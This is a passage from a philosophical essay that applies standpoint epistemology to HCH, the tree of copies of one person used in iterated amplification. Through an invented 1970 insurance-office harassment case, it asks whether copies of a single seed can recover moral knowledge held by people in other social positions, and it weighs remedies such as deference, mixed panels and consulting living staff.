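Tilton's comparison of two white feminists is more convincing. In 1975, Susan Brownmiller published a groundbreaking book on rape that, as Angela Davis pointed out, drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Three years earlier, Gerda Lerner had attacked that myth and explained how it worked together with the myth of the "bad" Black woman. Being white can't have determined what either of them could know. But Lerner wrote that Black women had seen the connection early and very clearly, so her example shows a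 white woman sharing an insight that Black women already had.

Tilton thinks people in dominant positions can achieve a standpoint only by starting from experiences that aren't their own, because their own lives don't supply the evidence. They can read what oppressed people write, talk with them, and question the stereotypes they grew up with, and doing more of this can get them further. But goodwill isn't enough. Mariana Ortega describes white feminists who profess love for women of colour and read some of their work, but still misunderstand them without realising it.

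Tilton also objects on political grounds. If ignorance were inescapable, nobody could be blamed for it, and the work of explaining oppression would always fall on those who suffer most from it. She criticises Kate Manne, whose book on misogyny concentrates on women as privileged as Manne herself. Manne's reason was that she would inevitably make a mess of going further. Tilton allows that there may be moral reasons for someone in Manne's position to leave a subject to others, but doesn't accept inability as an excuse.

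### Should people have to say who they are?

If social position affects what people know, listeners may want to know a speaker's position before deciding how far to trust them. Flanigan describes a norm, the standpoint expectation, under which speakers disclose their background and listeners raise or lower their trust accordingly. She objects to this norm, though she grants for the sake of argument that oppression can be an important source of knowledge.

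One of her examples is the minimum wage. A retail worker can say what it is like to live on it. An economist who has studied employment is better placed to say whether raising it would cost jobs, although other economists may disagree. The norm encourages the worker to present experience of low pay as expertise on employment, and listeners to dismiss the economist for being rich and white without finding a mistake in the argument. Whether the wage ought to rise also depends on how to weigh the worker's hardship against any lost jobs, which neither person's background settles.

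The norm also rewards exaggeration. The rapper known as the Notorious B.I.G. described a childhood of insults from the landlord and missed Christmases. His mother later told a reporter that her son had never missed a Christmas and that she had never owed any rent. Even an honest speaker can mislead an audience that takes one person's experience as typical of a whole group. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò also warns that "oppression is not a prep school" and that the people who get into influential circles may not represent the groups they seem to speak for.

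Speakers can have to disclose very private facts about themselves to be seen as credible. A victim of sexual violence may have to describe the attack before anyone will listen to her views on sexual violence, and a trans person may have to come out to be heard on trans healthcare. Once they disclose these facts, they lose control over what strangers know about them.

Flanigan argues against the norm mostly from examples like these. She acknowledges that some of the psychological research she cites on how identity affects reasoning is disputed or finds only small effects, so it is hard to say how often listeners would do better without the information. Her criticism also leaves much of standpoint theory intact. If people have to achieve a standpoint, a speaker's identity is weak evidence that they have one, so a theorist like Wylie has her own reasons to distrust the norm.

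Flanigan wants people to have more chances to speak anonymously. Anonymity works well for claims that anyone can check, such as when the last bus leaves. It works less well when a night worker writes that the walk home is bad enough to make someone quit, because a reader who can't check that will want to know whether the writer has ever made the walk.

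## Could copies of one person reason their way to what other social positions know?

Every copy of Hugh has the same memories, so if Hugh has never walked home from a night shift, no copy remembers doing so. Standpoint theory therefore seems to offer an objection to HCH with a single seed. Nobody appears to have published this objection, so the argument below is a reconstruction that applies standpoint theorists' claims about people to a tree of copies.

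1. Some moral knowledge depends on having a standpoint.
2. All copies of one person share one social position.
3. Deliberation among the copies doesn't add another position.
4. So the tree lacks the moral knowledge that depends on other standpoints.

Suppose Hugh manages an insurance office in 1970, before anyone had named sexual harassment. The firm's owners ask his tree whether the office has any customs that wrong its staff. The claims director compliments the typists on their figures, rests his hands on their shoulders while reading their work, and expects them to join him for drinks on Fridays. Everyone in the office, including Hugh, calls this being friendly.

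The second premise is close to true. Hugh may have been a junior clerk once, and his copies will remember it, but none of them has ever been a typist. The third premise is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a standpoint isn't the same as a social position. The argument needs two more claims: that only people in a position can achieve its standpoint, which Tilton denies, and that people without the standpoint can't get the knowledge another way.

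In the *Rachel Fraser* episode of their podcast Bio(un)ethical, Pierson and Gibert asked Fraser, a philosopher, whether people in dominant groups can share the insights of the oppressed. Fraser answered that it depends on how the oppressed got them. If living with the contradictions in a society leads people to a better theory of it, they can explain the theory to anyone willing to listen. If the knowledge consists partly of an experience, others may be unable to share it. The objection to HCH therefore has to be tested separately for each insight that a typist might have and Hugh might lack.

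### What the records contain

Facts are the easiest thing to bring into a tree. Hugh's copies can read every file in the office, which no real manager has time to do. Suppose there are six departments with eight women in each, and 16 of the 48 women resigned in the past two years. Six of the 16 worked for the claims director. If resignations were random, at least six would come from his department about 1% of the time, but copies who checked all six departments would find a cluster this large in at least one of them about 7% of the time.

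That justifies asking why they left. But the files list personal reasons for all six, and the copy who reads them may stop asking and assume, as Hugh always has, that young women leave when they marry.

Hugh's own observations can also mislead him. Fraser describes a servant whose employer believes she is meek. The employer rewards her when she confirms the belief and punishes her when she doesn't, so she becomes meek. If the claims director gives the best work to typists who laugh at his remarks, most of them will laugh, and Hugh will remember a cheerful department. Copies of Hugh share that memory, so adding more of them won't correct it. A typist could easily correct him if he asked her and she thought it was safe to answer.

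### A wrong without a name

Even if the tree learned exactly what the director does, Hugh might not see it as a wrong. Fraser describes a view on which the concepts of dominant groups are like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. A chemist who thinks in terms of phlogiston could fail to understand fire even with unlimited time. If Hugh's idea of friendliness is flawed in the same way, a billion copies of him could each spend a day on the question and still not see the wrong.

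Fraser also gives a reason to be more hopeful, which is that the people who named sexual harassment appealed to ideals many others already accepted, such as the idea that nobody should be demeaned at work. Hugh may accept this too. A copy asked "What demeans a person at work?" will probably start with shouting, insults and being sent on personal errands. A later copy could add unwanted attention, but nothing in Hugh's life makes this more likely to occur to him than many other possibilities.

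History gives some reason to doubt that people can work out by reasoning alone what others learn from experience. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, points out that women from various walks of life worked out the concept of harassment together, and that philosophers did not arrive at it in the ordinary course of their work. He thinks professional philosophers have hardly ever understood such an injustice before the people who suffered it had done the most important thinking. One reason he gives, drawn from Kristie Dotson, is that philosophers tend to start with the problems and theories their discipline already recognises.

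This is decent evidence against relying on long reasoning, since philosophers reason about ethics for a living. But few of them were looking for wrongs in offices, and Hugh's tree could put a million copies on the task. The copies might well include the right concept in a very long list, and would then have to recognise it. Hugh can check a proof by himself, but he would probably have to ask the person who receives a compliment whether it demeans her.

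A manager today can learn about harassment from a training manual. So the objection mainly concerns wrongs that nobody has named yet, which no seed can list in advance.

### Noticing and imagining

Someone can have a concept and still be bad at applying it. Chamberlain recounts the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely wants to end sexism and racism. Peter recognises blatant cases, and sometimes sees a subtle one after somebody explains it, but he can't extend the explanation to new cases. His female flatmates tell him that three men in the house are sexist and racist, which he hasn't noticed.

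If Peter were the seed, every copy would miss the same subtle cases. Explaining one case to a single copy wouldn't help the copies in other branches unless somebody passed the explanation on. Practice helps more than argument here. Vanello suggests that people who have suffered a wrong and reflected on it can train others to perceive it, much as they might teach a practical skill. Peter would need this training before developers copied him, and he might not ask for it because he wouldn't notice that he was missing anything.

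Fraser separates knowledge of basic moral principles from knowledge of what violates them. Hugh and the typists may agree that colleagues should treat each other as equals, while the typists are better at telling when this isn't happening. This is encouraging for the tree, because the typists may only have to tell Hugh things that matter under the morality he already has, rather than convert him to a new one.

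It is harder to pass on what an experience is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what that type of experience is like, which they couldn't have learned without having it, and also changes who they take themselves to be. Having a first child is one of her examples. She also uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all about colour but has never seen red. When Mary sees a red rose, she learns what red looks like.

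Vanello thinks the two changes happen together when a woman is harassed, because she learns what the wrong is like partly by having to revise her sense of who she is. He therefore expects listening and imagination to give outsiders only a partial understanding of that wrong.

Suppose a copy of Hugh tries to imagine being a typist. He pictures a female director complimenting his suit and decides he would be pleased. He may be right about himself, but he has imagined the remark in his own life, where he doesn't fear for his job and no one else has commented on his body that week.

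Chamberlain met a similar limit while teaching philosophy in an English prison. A prisoner he calls Nick told him it was a real injustice that nobody had offered the men a boiled egg in several years. Chamberlain believed him. He can see that a small deprivation might humiliate someone who already has little control over his life, but he still can't fully explain the injustice or judge how serious it is. Outsiders can also overestimate hardship. Chamberlain cites evidence that people who don't know anyone with Down syndrome typically underestimate how good life with it can be. So Hugh can't correct his imagination with a simple rule, such as assuming that other people's lives are worse than they look.

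How much this matters depends on the question. To find out whether the director's behaviour wrongs the typists, Hugh may only need to know that it hurts them. Lidal Dror thinks that whether someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than exactly what the hurt feels like. Vanello replies that this could reduce people to smoke alarms, which detect a wrong but can't explain it. If the owners then ask whether to dismiss a director who brings in half the firm's income, Hugh's copies have to weigh the harm against the money, and a poor sense of the harm could easily change their answer.

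### A reason to look, and people to look with

HCH can supply some of the motive to investigate that Hugh lacks. The owners have asked about the office's customs, each copy has part of the question to answer, and no copy can lose his job over what he finds. But every copy remembers liking the claims director and sitting through the Friday drinks without objecting. If the custom is wrong, Hugh has been part of it, which gives every copy a reason to avoid examining it. Neither reading nor long reasoning among the copies will remove that reason, because they all share it. The owners could tell some copies to build the best case they can against the office, which would at least make finding a wrong count as success, but Hugh would still decide where to search.

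Copies also have no separate experiences to compare, unlike the women who named harassment. Two copies of Hugh have the same memories of the office, so they would learn nothing by comparing them.

A social scientist made a related criticism in a comment on *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The commenter argued that Irving and Askell's experiments treat human values as a set of decision procedures shared by the whole species, a view that anthropologists and sociologists broadly reject. People form ethical judgments in a particular place, time and culture, through dealings with the world that a restricted experiment leaves out. The commenter was writing about debate, but a tree is even more restricted, since its copies deal only with questions from other copies and whatever they can read.

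If moral judgment forms this way, Hugh's did too, and his copies start with what he had learned when developers copied him. They can't learn more by living differently. Fraser says her social position changed when she married someone with an Indian passport, because this put her at odds with the Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system. Joining a union can also change a person's interests and allies. Hugh could do that before being copied, but a copy can't do it in 15 minutes.

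The copies of Hugh may be able to use what other people learned from a struggle without taking part in it, just as a patient can benefit from a drug without having run the trial. Of what the typists have and Hugh lacks, only what the experience is like seems impossible in principle to convey by explanation, and even that can be known to a greater or lesser degree. A copy could get the rest from outside the tree if it asked and believed the answer.

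### Taking the typist's word

Suppose a copy does ask, and a typist says that the Friday drinks are wrong but can't say why. Philosophers disagree about whether he should believe her. Most people are happy to take someone's word for a fact about penguins, but many find it odd to decide that eating meat is wrong just because a reliable friend says so.

In *Why You Ought to Defer* (2022), Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams argue that people outside a marginalised group have a duty to defer to its members' testimony about being marginalised. The duty is to act on the testimony as well as believe it, though other considerations can override it. *Moral Testimony under Oppression* (2017) argues that someone who is uncertain and thinks another person more reliable has a moral obligation *not* to defer. On that view, Hugh's doubts about his own judgment would not justify deferring to someone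 else.

Chamberlain mostly sides with Pearlman and Williams, but doubts their claim that marginalised people can generally give reasons for what they say. He cites studies by Jonathan Haidt and others, which he notes are controversial, in which people immediately judged an action wrong and then couldn't explain why. If he is right, this is a problem for HCH, where copies persuade each other with written reasons. A tree that accepts only claims with reasons attached will reject the complaints people make before they have a concept for what is wrong.

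Even if Hugh believed the typist, he could still lack moral understanding. Alison Hills argues that testimony can give people moral knowledge without this understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reason in their own words and work out the answer in similar cases. Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit an action deserves. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who charges fair prices to protect his reputation does the right thing, but not for the right reason.

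In *Moral advice and joint agency*, Wiland tries to answer this worry about credit. He argues that an adviser and the person who takes her advice can act together, even if only the adviser understands the reasons and only the other person carries out the action. For example, an orchestra's performance is partly the conductor's, even though the conductor makes no sound. In the same way, the typist and Hugh could together do the right thing for the right reason.

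Credit hardly matters for choosing a seed, because ending the Friday drinks would help the staff whether or not Hugh deserved praise for it. His lack of understanding matters more. If the director starts telephoning typists at home, a copy of Hugh who knows only that the drinks are wrong can't tell whether this is the same kind of wrong, and the copy above him can't check the answer either. Wiland limits his argument to cases where the person acts on the advice soon and the adviser stays around to help, but Hugh can't ask a typist further questions if he has only the typist's statement in a file.

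Hugh also has to decide whom to believe. Fraser compares him, in effect, to someone looking for a cancer specialist. We can check a doctor's medical training without already knowing who has cancer. But if Hugh can recognise a good judge of office customs only by whether she agrees with him, he won't learn much by asking her. He might well ask the secretary he has trusted for 20 years, though she may have kept her job by never complaining.

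Chamberlain considers a case where men complain that women are unfairly taking their jobs and the women disagree. He would trust the women, because they know the history of exclusion behind the change and men as a group are not marginalised. This judgment is sensible, but Hugh would need to have made it already. The rule can also mislead him. If Peter's flatmates kept accusing only the men who weren't white, Chamberlain thinks Peter should remember the racist stereotype of non-white men as sexual predators, and perhaps investigate before believing the flatmates.

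### Listening before being copied

*Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (Larson 2026) argues that an outsider can do better than defer. Larson defines an ally as someone who belongs to the privileged group, knows that the other group is oppressed, talks with and listens to its members, and acts to improve that group's position because of what they have learned. Such an ally can gain "secondhand" moral knowledge, an idea Larson takes from Jennifer Lackey. This knowledge has the same content as that of the people who lived through the wrong, and Larson sees no good reason to deny that an ally who has it can achieve a standpoint.

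Larson's argument gives developers a reason to care about what a seed did before being copied. A Hugh who had spent months talking with typists could bring what he learned to every node of the tree. Copies who only read what typists wrote would probably learn less, because they couldn't respond as the typists told their stories. In Lackey's account, listeners help shape a story by responding to it, for example by gasping or looking sad, and a listener who doesn't respond properly can affect what speakers manage to say and even what they themselves understand.

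The account is less useful for the Hugh of 1970. Larson explains how a sympathetic outsider can learn more, but an ally in Larson's sense already knows that the group is oppressed. Hugh thinks everyone in the office gets on well, so he first needs a reason to start listening.

### A standing order to ask

Designers could tell every copy who assesses a custom to find the people subject to it and ask for their accounts, whether or not anything seems wrong. Somebody would then speak to the typists even if Hugh did not suspect the claims director.

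*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a short essay on how to conduct an inquiry, gives advice on whom to ask. If an inquirer knows only that one person belongs to an oppressed group and another doesn't, they should ask the first about oppression. But membership is just a rough sign of what makes someone worth asking: relevant experience, a reason to notice wrongs, and contact with others who know about them. An inquirer who can find out about these directly should rely on them more than on membership. Hugh's copies should therefore seek out the eight women who worked for the claims director, including the six who left, before asking women in other departments.

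Asking several people makes a large difference when each is reluctant to talk. Suppose each of the eight has a 20% chance of telling a stranger what the director did, and they decide independently. Asking one of them gives a 20% chance of getting an account, and asking all eight raises the chance of getting at least one to 83%. If only one woman speaks, however, a copy may decide that she had a personal quarrel with the director. The rule gets her account into the tree, but Hugh still judges how much weight to give it.

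He also decides who counts as affected. The cleaners work for a contractor and come after everyone has gone home, so it may not occur to him that they are staff.

### Replacing the manager

The objection is therefore right about some of what Hugh would miss, though it doesn't show that he could never learn it. The owners could respond by choosing another seed, such as Joan, who has typed for the claims director for three years. A tree of Joans might ask about him straight away. But Joan also has only one social position, and her copies may know no more than Hugh's about what the cleaners put up with. She could also sincerely agree that the director is only being friendly. Tilton and Toole note in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* that women's experiences of oppression differ by race and class, so women don't all share a single position that Joan could supply.

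The way the owners find Joan is also a problem. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò opposes what he calls deference epistemology, the practice of handing questions about a group to whichever of its members is present. Tilton and Toole retell his example of Helen, a journalist who isn't Black and offered him a story about Blackness because she had "no idea what it is like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor, and a journalist looking for someone to write a story is more likely to know a professor than a man in prison. Táíwò uses the term "elite capture" for the way a group's better-placed members can end up controlling what was meant for the whole group.

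Copying makes this worse. If Helen asks the wrong person, she gets one misleading article, which other writers can dispute. But suppose the owners choose the typist they know best, perhaps because she is confident and gets on with managers. A billion copies of her will then share her view and agree that they speak for the typists. The owners would hear from no typist who disagreed, and might think they had dealt with the problem.

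Tilton and Toole add that people who habitually defer don't develop the skills to ask critical questions or look for evidence themselves. They conclude that, under standpoint theory, marginalised people should be included in an inquiry, but everyone else need not adopt those people's conclusions. Copies who last 15 minutes have few skills to lose. But in iterated amplification, a model trained on transcripts in which Hugh always repeats Joan's verdict would learn to repeat it too, and might never learn how to examine a custom that Joan hasn't mentioned.

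A mixed panel would include more social positions. But a panel of one typist, one cleaner and one manager would still lack what produced the concept of harassment, because the typist would have no other typist to compare experiences with. The owners would need to recruit several people from the same position and let them meet for weeks or months before copying anyone. They would also need a way to stop the rest of the panel from outvoting the group on everything it found.

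### Asking people outside the tree

Copies could also send some questions to living people. The typists could then answer follow-up questions, change their minds after talking to each other, and tell Hugh that he has asked the wrong thing. This comes closest to the continuing discussion with marginalised people that Chamberlain recommends for philosophers, which starts from trust and lets both sides examine what they believe. He warns against merely collecting people's judgments as data. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, argue that taking part well in shared deliberation can require some moral deference, so Hugh might sometimes have to accept a typist's judgment for the conversation to continue.

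Consulting living people is slow, however. A ten-level tree has about a billion questions on its bottom level. If one in a million of them went to a living person for an hour, the conversations would still take about a thousand hours, or 25 working weeks for one person. Pearlman and Williams also think it can be exploitative to keep demanding that marginalised people explain themselves, so the firm should at least pay the typists for their time and let them decline.

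With so few consultations available, the choice of questions matters a lot. If copies refer only the questions that worry them, the typists won't see the ones that fall in Hugh's blind spots. Designers could also pick some questions at random, and let the people they consult read the tree's list of subquestions and add to it. A typist who saw headings for pay, hours and the length of the lunch break could add one for the claims director.

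The owners could also decide that no seed should answer questions like this, and leave them to the staff. An elected committee with the power to change the office's customs would know more than Hugh about some of them and would have a better claim to decide. But this works only for questions that somebody recognises as belonging to the staff. In 1970, the Friday drinks would probably have looked like a minor question about office morale, and Hugh's tree would have answered it. Refusing to answer also has a drawback, because if the owners never put the question to the staff, the drinks go on as before.
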